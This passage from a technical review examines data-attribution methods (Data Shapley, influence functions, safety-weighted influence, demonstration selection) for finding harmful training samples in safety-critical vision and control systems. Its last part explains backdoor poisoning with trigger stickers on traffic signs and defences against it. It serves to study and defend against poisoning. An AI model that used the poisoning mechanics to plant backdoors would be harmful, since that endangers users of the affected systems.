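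Samples with very large gradients can distort such rankings. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that the influence of some outliers is overestimated for this reason. An image with a rare but correct label could therefore rank high for almost any test error.

### Data Shapley and the problem of copies

Pruthi and colleagues point out a weakness of any method that removes one sample at a time. If a dataset contains two copies of an image, deleting one may change nothing, even when the copies together have a large effect. Railway data contains many near-copies because a camera records the same worker in many consecutive frames.

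Data Shapley deals with this by measuring what a sample adds to many different subsets of the training data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint reward among players. Let V(S) be the performance, such as accuracy on a validation set, of a model trained on the subset S. The value of sample i is

φ_i = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

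The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. The formula averages the gain from adding i over all subsets of each size, then averages the results across sizes. Since V measures performance, not loss, harmful samples have negative values.

Suppose a training set contains two identical mislabelled images, and including either one or both lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. Removing only one leaves accuracy at 80%, so a leave-one-out test gives each image a value of zero. Data Shapley instead averages an image's effect over the possible orders of adding the images. If we consider only these two, each lowers accuracy by 10 points when added first and has no effect when added second, so each has a value of −5 points.

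Four conditions, or axioms, single out this formula:

- A sample that never changes performance, whichever subset it joins, has a value of zero.
- Two samples that always make the same difference have the same value.
- If the performance score is a sum of two scores, a sample's value is the sum of its values for each.
- The values of all samples add up to the difference between the performance with the full dataset and with none.

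Leave-one-out values satisfy the first three conditions, although Ghorbani and Zou, who list only those three, write that they do not. The values fail the fourth condition, which is part of the original theorem in game theory. In the example, the two leave-one-out values add up to zero, although the two images together lower performance by 10 points.

These axioms are a good justification for dividing credit or payment among data suppliers, but a weaker one for cleaning a dataset, because none of them implies that removing the lowest-valued samples produces the best model. Still, Data Shapley has become a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare, according to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024).

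The exact calculation would require training a model on every subset of the samples, and 2,000 samples have 2²⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou instead put the samples in a random order, add them one at a time, retrain after each addition and record the change in performance. They stop adding samples once performance hardly changes, and average each sample's recorded changes over many random orders. This still requires thousands of training runs, so researchers usually apply it to simple models.

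### Shapley values on chest X-rays

Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, applied the method to ChestX-ray14, whose labels come from software that searched the text of X-ray reports. They took 2,000 training images and used an existing network to turn each into a list of features. They then calculated each image's value for a logistic regression model that recognises pneumonia. Three radiologists relabelled the 100 images with the lowest values, the 100 with the highest and 100 random ones:

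| | Wrong labels | Wrongly labelled "pneumonia" | Wrongly labelled "no pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lowest values | 65 | 13 | 52 |
| 100 highest values | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 100 random images | 20 | 4 | 16 |

This is stronger evidence than the CheXpert study provides, because the errors are real and doctors confirmed them. The precision of 65% is more than three times the rate among random images. Recall is low if reviewers stop at 100 images, because a 20% error rate would mean about 400 wrong labels in the training set, and the 65 they found are only 16% of those.

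The 22 wrong labels among the most valuable images show that an error can even help a model. All 22 X-rays showed an abnormality other than pneumonia. Tang and colleagues think these extra examples of abnormal lungs were useful to the model because only 10% of the training images had the label "pneumonia". Correcting the labels would still be right, since a model that confuses other diseases with pneumonia is not safe to use. But it could lower the measured accuracy, so developers should not judge a correction only by whether accuracy rises.

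Tang and colleagues also retrained the model after removing the images with the lowest values. Accuracy and recall for pneumonia rose, while removing random images had little effect. This is direct evidence that the low-value images were harmful as a group, but wrong labels may be only part of the reason. About half of the validation and test images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 10% of the training images. Of the 100 images with the lowest values, 87 were labelled "no pneumonia", so removing them also brought the training set closer to the balance of the test set. Removing random images labelled "no pneumonia" would have been a fairer comparison.

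The validation and test labels also came from ChestX-ray14, so they probably contain many of the same errors. An image's value depends on the validation set, and *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) is devoted to this problem. If the validation set for a train's person detector had no night scenes, the only night image in the training data would get little or no value.

### Are influence estimates accurate in deep networks?

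The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Deep networks violate both assumptions. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the estimates with the actual effects of removing single samples and training further. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.95 in a small network with 2,600 weights but 0.24 in ResNet50. For ResNet50, the correlation was 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and below 0.15 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, for both test images they tried there.

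The estimates also depended on settings that have little to do with the data. In a small network trained on measurements of iris flowers, the rank correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.51 when Basu and colleagues switched off weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On MNIST, the estimates were much more accurate for the most influential training samples than for those with low scores. This inaccuracy matters less when developers only need to find the most influential samples, but it makes a low score poor evidence that a sample is harmless.

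Their ImageNet experiment showed that the test itself can be unreliable. When they trained the network a little longer on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change that can easily hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million photographs. A low correlation could therefore mean that the influence estimate was wrong, that the retrained result was mostly noise, or both. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also re-examined these experiments, including the measures used to validate influence estimates, because the cause of the fragility remained unclear.

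Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement to five sources. Three of them account for most of it:

- An influence estimate describes a small move away from the trained weights. Retraining from a random start can end at a different minimum.
- Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the original ones, and ordinary retraining has no such constraint.
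- Most networks have not finished converging when developers stop training, so part of what retraining changes is simply the effect of training for longer.

The other two are the first-order error, as in the example of the five numbers, and the error in approximating H⁻¹. Both were much smaller in these experiments. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. It describes what happens if one starts from the trained network and lowers the weight of a sample, while penalising changes to the network's other predictions and large changes to its weights. They deleted 20 random samples in turn for each type of network and compared the estimated changes in test loss on MNIST with the results of three procedures:

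| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | Correlation with further training | Correlation with the new quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 samples per network, the first two columns are very noisy, so their negative values do not show that the estimates are systematically reversed. These columns look worse than the correlations from Basu and colleagues partly because they tested the most influential samples, whose effects are easier to measure. The last column is convincing because it is high for every network.

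Both papers are right about what they measured, and which result matters depends on what developers want to claim. If they use influence to choose which X-rays a radiologist should check, it hardly matters that the estimate differs from retraining, because the radiologist decides whether the label is wrong. Correlation with the new quantity is not enough to support a claim that removing a sample makes the system safer, because that claim is about retraining: developers will deploy a new network trained on the cleaned data.

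### Testing influence by retraining

Recent work mostly measures how accurate attribution methods are on groups of samples. To compute the linear datamodeling score, researchers train many models, each on a different subset of the data. For each subset, the attribution method predicts the model's output by adding up the influences of the samples in it. The score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation experiments also used networks trained on different subsets, but to measure influence directly rather than to check an estimate that takes less compute.

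*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) used this score to test a compressed form of influence functions for language models. The method stores each sample's gradient in up to 20 times less space than LoGRA, an earlier method, with equal or better accuracy. In one test with 1,000 queries and 233,000 training samples, it reduced the time from 211 seconds to 7. Keeping more detail in the gradients improved the score, and a rough approximation of the Hessian worked nearly as well as the full one.

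Most of this progress is in reducing computation. The tests that involved retraining on subsets used GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, Li and colleagues report a different measure that needs no such retraining, presumably because it would take far too much computation. The results also concern text, so they do not show how well the method would trace a person detector's errors. And a good score on random subsets does not guarantee accuracy for the few samples ranked most suspect, which are the ones developers would remove.

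Jørgensen and colleagues do not report retraining after removing or correcting the suspect images, so the benefit of using influence to clean CheXpert is unknown. They could feasibly test this with ResNet18 by correcting the labels of the 500 most harmful images, retraining, and comparing the result with a network trained after correcting 500 random ones. Each version needs several runs because accuracy varies with the random starting weights. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 percentage points, detecting a 0.3-point improvement with 80% probability takes about 16 runs per version.

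Developers of a train's person detector could do the same, but they would need to compare the versions on how often they miss people at night or in front of a tunnel, not on average accuracy.

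## Finding demonstrations that make a controller unsafe

A train's person detector passes its results to a controller, the software that sets the motor and the brakes. The controller can be a neural network that engineers train by behaviour cloning, which means training it to imitate an expert's demonstrations. Each demonstration is a sequence of states, such as positions and speeds, with the action the expert took in each one. The training loss is usually the squared difference between the network's action and the expert's.

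This loss is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a train must stay at least 5 metres behind another. At 300 metres the controller brakes 0.3 m/s² less than the expert, and at 6 metres it brakes 0.1 m/s² less. The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, so the first error adds nine times as much to the loss, although the train has 295 metres left to correct it.

Tests on a real robot arm show that prediction error can be misleading. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared the error on held-out demonstrations with the outcomes of 930 attempts to pick up a ball. The type of network with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. The arm never moved in 96% of those attempts, a failure that held-out demonstrations cannot reveal because the demonstrator always moved. The errors are not quite comparable between networks, since they cover 24 steps for one network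 and 100 for another. Lower error did go with higher success in one case, among the attempts in which the network SmolVLA moved the arm (a rank correlation of −0.81).

An average can also hide the steps that matter. Turns make up only 5–6% of the samples in the simulated driving data from *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), and the error on them remained about 2 to 2.6 times as high as on straight roads.

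### Measuring influence on safety

*IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the influence formula but replaces the prediction loss on the test side with a measure of safety violations. It describes each safety limit by a function g(x) of the state x, with g(x) ≤ 0 when the state is safe. For the train, g = 5 − d, where d is the distance in metres to the train in front.

Simply counting violations would not work, because the count does not change when the train moves from 5.5 to 5.4 metres, so its gradient is zero. Li and colleagues therefore use the softplus function, which rises smoothly as the state approaches the limit:

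φ(g) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βg))

A larger β makes the rise sharper. The safety loss of a test run adds up φ over all its time steps and all its limits. The slope of φ is 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), and it determines how much each step counts. With β = 2 per metre, the values for the train are:

| Distance | g | Softplus | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | −5 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| 5.5 m | −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
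| 5 m | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 4 m | 1 | 1.06 | 0.88 |

The safety influence of a demonstration τ on a test run is

I_safety = −∇L_safety(test run)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(τ)

A positive value means that more weight on the demonstration would bring the controller closer to a violation, or further into one. At each step, the gradient of the safety loss is the slope from the table multiplied by how much the network's weights affect the action, how much the action affects the next state, and how much that state affects g. If these effects are the same at every step, a step at 5.5 metres counts almost 6,000 times as much as one at 10 metres. Li and colleagues conclude that steps near a limit dominate the result. This is true of test runs that stay safe, but in a run that breaks the limit, the steps beyond it count most, up to twice as much as a step exactly at it.

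This is a more direct link to harm than a label audit can offer, but the calculation follows each action for only one step. A train usually gets too close because it started braking too late, perhaps a hundred metres earlier, and the slope is practically zero at that distance. The score may therefore pick out demonstrations that affect the last moments before a violation and miss the one from which the controller learned to brake late.

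*IF-CPS* adds two scores that account for time, though both go back to using the prediction loss. Trajectory influence multiplies the influence at step t by 0.99^t, so early steps count slightly more. Propagated influence also multiplies it by the amount a small disturbance at the start of the run would have grown by step t. This second weight seems backwards, because it favors later steps when disturbances grow, even though later errors have less time to grow. If disturbances grow by 10% per step, an error at the start grows almost sevenfold in 20 steps, while an error at the end doesn't grow at all. The final score rescales all three influences to between 0 and 1 and averages them.

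Developers also need a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Li and colleagues advise developers without a reliable model to use only the safety and trajectory scores, but the safety gradient also requires one, because it includes the effect of an action on the next state. The safety score also covers only the test runs that developers choose. If no test run comes near a person on the track, a demonstration that makes the controller dangerous in that situation gets no safety influence for that danger.

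### Tests on six simulated systems

Li and colleagues trained small networks, with two layers of 64 units, on 100 demonstrations for each of six simulated systems. They introduced faulty demonstrations at rates of 5% to 20%, either replacing original ones or adding to them, and compared their score with ordinary influence functions and random scores. They do not say what was wrong with the faulty demonstrations, which makes the results hard to interpret, since random actions are much easier to find than braking that is consistently a little late.

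The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty demonstration ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the AUROC with 10% faulty demonstrations, then how many of 20 faulty demonstrations were among the 30 that the method would remove:

| System | Ordinary influence | Safety influence only | Combined score | Faulty ones among 30 |
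|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 14 |
| Pendulum | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 13 |
| Lunar lander | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Quadrotor | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Building temperature | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 15 |
| Chemical reactor | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 16 |

Of the 30 demonstrations the method removes, 12 to 20 are faulty, which gives a recall of 60% to 100% and a precision of 40% to 67%. This is much better than chance, since removing 30 at random would catch six faulty ones on average, but developers would also discard 10 to 18 sound demonstrations.

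The comparison with ordinary influence is less convincing. Across six systems and four fault rates, this baseline scored below 0.5 in 11 of 24 cases. For the quadrotor with 5% faults it scored 0.00, so reversing its ranking would have found every fault. Each result is an average of only three runs. The quadrotor's 0.67 has a standard deviation of 0.47, as would happen if two runs ranked the demonstrations perfectly and the third ranked them exactly backwards. The average and spread are the same at the 20% fault rate, so the perfect 20 out of 20 in the table probably comes from a favourable run.

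There is also reason to doubt the results for trajectory influence. It uses the same loss as ordinary influence and differs only in the factor 0.99^t, which falls from 1 to 0.61 over 50 steps, a length the paper treats as typical. This mild reweighting should hardly change a ranking, yet the AUROC was 0.70 rather than 0.33 for the reactor and 0.80 rather than 0.50 for the building. Either the results are very noisy or the two implementations differ in some other way. The paper's text also reports 18 wins, 2 ties and 4 losses against the baseline, while its published scores give 20 wins, 3 ties and 1 loss.

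Li and colleagues retrained controllers after removing 30% of the demonstrations, but they show the outcome only as plots of single runs. The retrained quadrotor follows its figure of eight again, and the reactor no longer overshoots towards its limit of 400 kelvin. They do not count violations before and after the removal, or compare the result with removing 30% at random. The experiments therefore show that the score often finds planted faults, but not that using it to remove demonstrations makes a controller break its limits less often.

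Demonstrations close to a limit also tend to have larger scores, with reported correlations of 0.18 to 0.55. This is weak evidence of harm, because the safety score gives more weight to states near a limit by design.

### Cleaning the data behind a safety filter

A control barrier function takes a different approach to safety. It is a function h of the state that is positive when the system is safe, such as a robot's spare distance to an obstacle. A filter adjusts each planned action as little as possible so that

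ḧ + (γ₀ + γ₁)ḣ + γ₀γ₁h ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and ḧ is the rate at which ḣ changes. Higher values of γ₀ and γ₁ let the robot drive less cautiously. Suppose it has 2 metres to spare and approaches at 1 m/s. With γ₀ = γ₁ = 1, the condition is ḧ ≥ 0, so the robot may keep its speed. With both at 0.5, the condition is ḧ ≥ 0.5, so the robot has to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more.

*Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Li, Li and Chen, 2026) studies a robot that uses a network to predict how risky each setting of γ₀ and γ₁ would be, then chooses the least conservative setting with acceptable risk. The network's training samples are simulated situations, not demonstrations. Of 1,500 simulations, 236 ended in a collision or deadlock. Li, Li and Chen gave each training sample a TracIn score for its effect on 68 high-risk test points and combined this with the sample's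 self-influence at a ratio of 70 to 30. They then removed the 10% of samples with the highest combined scores and retrained the network.

The root-mean-square prediction error on test data fell from 4.39 to 2.83. In a scene with 16 obstacles, the robot collided three times using the original network and never using the retrained one. With one obstacle, the two networks behaved identically in 20 runs. This is a better test than the one in *IF-CPS* because it counts collisions after retraining, but the difference comes from a single scene.

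Three details make it doubtful that removing harmful samples caused the improvement:

- The original network had 1,050 training samples, and removing 10% should leave 945, but the paper lists 661. All its figures fit removal from 735 samples, which is 70% of 1,050. The retrained networks may therefore have used a different split of the data, perhaps with a different test set.
- The 68 points used to choose the samples belong to the test data, so the measured error partly rewards the selection for fitting those points.
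- The formula has the same sign as in the original TracIn paper, where a positive score marks a helpful sample. Li and colleagues treat positive scores as harmful. They report that 80.8% of the samples have one, which is much easier to believe if positive means helpful.

The code may use the opposite sign from the formula. If it doesn't, the method removed some of the most useful samples and the error fell for another reason. Removing a random 10% from the same split would have provided a check.

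### What the safety guarantee requires

The paper's main theorem assumes that an ideal controller, which knows the true risk of every setting, keeps the left side of the barrier condition at least δ above zero in every safe state. If the network's prediction is never wrong by more than ε, the learned controller loses at most about 3.8 × 1.41 × ε ≈ 5.4ε of this margin, so it stays safe as long as 5.4ε ≤ δ. The theorem does not show that the ideal controller has such a margin on this robot.

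Li and colleagues calculate that cleaning the data lowers the required margin δ from 78.3 to 47.7. They base their claim that the certified safe region grew by 39% on this drop, but they did not measure the region or the ideal controller's actual margin. A margin of 47.7 is hardly realistic for the simulated robots, which start at no more than 1 m/s. If h is a distance in metres, a robot standing still at the limit, where h and ḣ are both zero, would have to accelerate away at 47.7 m/s², almost five times the acceleration of gravity.

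The paper also gives a probability of at least 93% that the robot stays safe if the margin is 10. But a margin of 10 allows a maximum prediction error of only about 1.9, and the retrained network's root-mean-square error is 2.83. The maximum error must be at least that large, so the condition fails on the test data. The guarantee also requires a rule that averages smoothly over the settings, but the experiments appear to use one that picks the boldest setting that passes a risk check. The theorem may be useful to developers who can measure δ and ε, but it does not certify the controller in the paper.

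### Results on real robots

Influence-based cleaning has worked on real robots, where it can do without a model of the dynamics. The method of Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, runs the trained controller m times and gives each run τ a return R of 1 for success or −1 for failure. It then estimates A(ξ, τ), the amount by which a demonstration ξ made the actions in that run more likely. Apart from a correction for length, the score is

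score(ξ) = (1/m) · Σ R(τ) · A(ξ, τ)

A demonstration gets a negative score if the actions it made more likely were mostly in failed runs. Running the real robot shows the consequences of each action, so nobody has to model them.

In one test, a robot arm had to put a bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest lifted it. Agia and colleagues changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked, and the original controller failed every time. A controller trained on demonstrations selected by score succeeded in 84% to 88% of 25 runs. In another test, the arm often pulled out a book from under another, which then fell. The cause was a misleading link between the background colour and the direction of pulling, and selecting demonstrations raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. All the demonstrations in both tests had succeeded, so a reviewer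 checking them one by one would have found nothing wrong.

In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) started with 60 successful and 40 failed attempts to grasp a banana. They compared the gradients of these attempts with those of ten successful ones and kept the 60 with the most similar gradients. Successful attempts made up 83.6% of the data they kept. The retrained robot succeeded in 86.7% of its attempts, compared with 56.7% for the best alternative method. Lee and colleagues knew how many attempts had failed, which developers usually don't.

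The gain was smaller for a much larger network that learned six tasks together. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 68% success over 150 trials after training on a selected two-thirds of the demonstrations, compared with 60% for all of them and 50% for a random two-thirds. The improvement over random selection is clear, but the 8-point improvement over the full dataset could be due to chance.

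These robot experiments measured whether the task succeeded, not how often the robot broke a safety limit, and one can improve without the other. *PAD* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used influence to select simulated driving demonstrations by a score that combines safety with progress along the route. On one benchmark, the overall score rose from 84.8 to 88.3 and progress from 87.6 to 96.6, but the collision-avoidance score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. On a harder benchmark, the collision-avoidance score in the second stage rose from 80.5 to 83.3, but adding a random selection of the same size raised it to 83.8.

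Developers could adapt the method in *CUPID* by setting the return R to −1 whenever the robot breaks a limit. This works only if violations are common. If one run in 1,000 breaks a limit, 25 test runs have a 97.5% chance of containing no violation, and developers then can't use the scores to tell which demonstrations are dangerous. Using the negative of the softplus safety loss as the return would help, because a run that passes a person at 5.5 metres would score lower than one that passes at 10 metres.

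## Detecting deliberately planted samples in traffic-sign data

Test runs also fail to reveal a backdoor, a weakness that an attacker builds into a model through its training data. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a few samples that tie a hidden pattern, called the trigger, to a wrong label. The network learns this link but still classifies ordinary images correctly, so its test accuracy looks normal. When the trigger appears, the network makes the mistake the attacker chose.

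*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier demonstration in which the training data contained stop signs that had a special sticker and were labelled "speed limit". The trained network recognised ordinary stop signs but classified those with the sticker as speed limits.

Each of those samples is a label error, but confident learning could miss them. If its network trains on other planted signs, the network learns the trigger and gives the wrong label a high probability. Many methods for finding planted samples therefore examine the network's embeddings instead of its predictions.

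### Spectral signatures

A network that has learned a backdoor must represent the trigger strongly, because the trigger alone decides the label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find planted images. They train a network on the suspect dataset and then do the following for each class:

1. Record the embedding R(x) of every image with that label, taken from one of the network's later layers.
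2. Centre the embeddings by subtracting their mean, R̄.
3. Put the centred embeddings into a matrix, one per row, and compute its top singular vector v. This is the direction in which the embeddings vary most.
4. Give each image the outlier score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of planted samples that the developers expect.

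Finally, they train a new network on the remaining images.

Suppose that 1,000 images are labelled "speed limit", that 50 of them are planted stop signs, and that each embedding has only two numbers. The genuine images centre on (0, 0), with a variance of 1 horizontally and 4 vertically, and the vertical number mostly reflects brightness. The planted images have the same spread but centre on (12, 0), so the mean of all the images is (0.6, 0). The gap between the two groups raises the horizontal variance to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 12² = 7.84. This exceeds the vertical variance, so v, the direction of greatest variance, is horizontal. An image's score is its squared distance from the mean along v, which is (12 − 0.6)² ≈ 130 for a typical planted image and (0 − 0.6)² ≈ 0.4 for a typical genuine one. Removing the 75 highest-scoring images discards the 50 planted ones and 25 genuine ones.

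If only 10 of the 1,000 images were planted, the horizontal variance would be 2.43. The embeddings would then vary most in brightness, and the planted images would score no higher than the genuine ones. The method would delete the brightest and darkest speed-limit signs, including night images, and keep most of the planted ones.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if their means are far enough apart:

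‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

μ_D and μ_W are the mean embeddings of the genuine and planted images, ε is the fraction of images in the class that are planted, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. If this condition holds, there is a cut-off along v with less than a fraction ε of the genuine images beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the planted images within it.

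In the example σ² is 4, so the condition requires a distance of about 22 when 5% of the class is planted. The method worked at a distance of 12, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The required distance rises to 49 at 1% and 155 at 0.1%. Developers cannot check the condition on their own data because they would need to know which samples are planted.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 planted images added to a class of 5,000. The method removed every planted image in nine of the 16 runs in the main results. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, a recall of 77%. Even then, the retrained network assigned 2% of trigger images to the attacker's class, down from 74% before removal and close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. This is direct evidence that removing the samples removed the harm. The method also worked when Tran and colleagues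 merged cats and dogs into one varied class, so it may work for a class like "speed limit" that covers signs with different numbers.

But the precision is very low. With 250 planted images, the procedure removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, so at most 6.7% of the removed images are planted. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, but this average could hide losses on rare signs. Researchers still build on the method. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code.

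### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues also compare embeddings within each class, but sort them into two groups. They take the outputs of the last hidden layer, compress them to a few dimensions, and apply k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters around their means. In their experiments, more than 99% of the planted samples ended up in a different cluster from the genuine ones.

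Since k-means produces two clusters whether or not anyone has planted samples, developers still have to decide whether one of them is suspicious. Chen and colleagues suggest three checks:

- **Size.** Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score of a sample is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its mean distance to its own cluster and b its mean distance to the other one. A high average means that the class really does consist of two groups. They recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.
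- **Retraining.** Developers train a new network without the suspicious cluster and let it classify the removed images. If it assigns most of them to one other class, they are probably planted.

A person can then look at a mosaic of the images in the cluster. In a test on LISA, a collection of American traffic signs, the mosaic for the suspicious "speed limit" cluster showed stop signs with a note stuck on them. A mosaic is more useful than a score because it shows the reviewer what is wrong and what the correct label is.

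The method needs no trusted data, but its automatic checks can mistake genuine images for planted ones. For example, correctly labelled night images may form a small, distinct cluster. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that some clean sets of images had higher silhouette scores in its tests than sets containing backdoor samples. The checks can also miss planted images with subtle triggers, because, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes, their embeddings overlap with those of genuine images.

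### A test based on conformal prediction

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They set out to prove that any attack that works can be detected, whatever the trigger looks like and however much computing power the attacker has.

The test uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels for an image instead of a single one. A non-conformity score measures how unusual a label would be for an image, given a dataset. The label's p-value is the share of samples, including the new one, that are at least as unusual as the new image with that label. If 61 of 99 samples score at least as high as a new image with the label "stop", the p-value for "stop" is 62/100, or 0.62. The prediction set contains every label with a p-value above a chosen threshold ε.

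The correct label is in this set with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the samples and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The new image, with its correct label, is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking from most to least unusual, so the chance that it is among the most unusual fraction ε is at most ε. Exchangeability fails if, for example, all the samples were taken in summer and the new image in winter.

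To test for poisoning, Esfandiari and colleagues calculate the p-values twice, once with a trusted dataset and once with the suspect one. For a stop sign with a trigger, the results might be:

| Label | p-value, trusted data | p-value, suspect data | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Yield | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The test takes the largest value in the last column, 0.02. This is below the threshold ε = 0.05, so no label is in both prediction sets, and the test flags the image. For an ordinary stop sign, "stop" would have a high p-value under both datasets, so the sets would overlap.

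### What the theorem guarantees

According to the paper, if both datasets are clean, the two sets share the correct label with a probability of at least (1 − ε)². At ε = 0.05, the test would therefore raise a false alarm for at most 9.75% of clean images. The proof assumes that the two sequences of samples are independent, which is impossible in general because both include the image under test. Without this assumption, the bound rises only slightly, to 10%, because each of the two sets omits the correct label with a probability of at most 5%.

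The guarantee for detection depends on how the paper defines an effective attack. An attack is effective on an image at level r if it meets two conditions:

- With the trusted data, the p-value of the attacker's label is below r and below that of the correct label.
- With the poisoned data, the attacker's label is the only one with a p-value above r.

At ε = r, one prediction set then contains only the attacker's label and the other excludes it, so the sets cannot overlap. The test therefore always flags such an image, but this follows almost immediately from the definition.

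The main theorem extends this to whole datasets. If the clean dataset is exchangeable and the attack is effective, the probability that the prediction sets overlap is less than (1 − ε)². At ε = 0.05 this bound is 90.25%, so the theorem guarantees only that the test misses fewer than about 90% of the poisoned images. That is better than guessing, as the paper says, but far too weak for a safety case.

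An attack can also be dangerous without meeting the paper's definition of an effective attack. Suppose a blurred sign shows a limit of 60. With trusted data, "60" has a p-value of 0.50 and "80" has 0.40. With poisoned data, "60" falls to 0.10 and "80" to 0.30. The most plausible label has changed from 60 to 80, but no value of r satisfies the definition, because r would have to be above 0.40 and below 0.30. A test at ε = 0.05 would not flag the image. The guarantee is therefore weaker for signs that resemble each other.

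### Results on GTSRB and CIFAR-10

The experiments worked much better than the theorem promises. Esfandiari and colleagues tested a visible trigger on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and what share of trigger images the test missed at ε = 0.05:

| Poison rate | GTSRB, attack success | GTSRB, missed | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, missed |
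|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 100% | 10.0% | 90.2% |
| 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 69.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 97.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.2% | 99.4% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 100% | 1.4% |

The false alarm rate was at most 0.2% on GTSRB and 1.6% on CIFAR-10. At every poison rate, the poisoned network's accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about one percentage point of the clean network's, so testing on such images would not have revealed the poisoning.

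On GTSRB, attack success jumps from 1.5% at a poison rate of 0.002% to 87.8% at 0.01%. The paper compares this to a phase transition at a rate of "around 0.002" (a percentage, according to its tables). On CIFAR-10, 0.002% of the 50,000 training images is one image, but the software appears to have chosen new images to poison in each pass, so the network would have seen about 200 different poisoned images over 200 passes. The threshold therefore does not show how many samples an attacker would have to plant in a fixed dataset.

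Detection improves as the attack becomes stronger, as the theory predicts, but the test still misses some successful attacks. At a poison rate of 0.01% on GTSRB, the attack failed on about 12% of images and the test missed 27.5%, so the attack must have succeeded without detection on roughly 15%. The miss rate also depends on ε, and was 44% at ε = 0.01 for the same poison rate.

These figures describe 500 held-out images with the trigger and 500 without it. They do not measure recall for the planted training samples, which developers need to find before they can clean a dataset. Developers could run each suspect training sample through the test, but a network can memorise the label of a rare sample during training. If the trusted data contains nothing similar, the two prediction sets may differ, and the test would flag a correct sample that the model needs.

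The trusted dataset in these experiments was the complete training set before poisoning. A developer who had that dataset could find every altered image by comparing files. The test would be more useful if it worked with a smaller or older trusted dataset, but Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how little clean data would be enough.

The conformal test was compared with confusion training, which Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. Confusion training trains a network on the suspect data plus a few clean images with random labels and a large weight. The random labels stop the network from learning what ordinary signs look like but not from learning the trigger, so the samples it still fits are probably the planted ones. On GTSRB, confusion training missed 0.2% and had 0.4% false alarms, while the conformal test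 missed 1.4% and had no false alarms. The setup of the comparison favours the conformal test, because confusion training looks for planted training samples and needs only 250 to 2,000 clean images on CIFAR-10.

### Planted pattern or natural feature?

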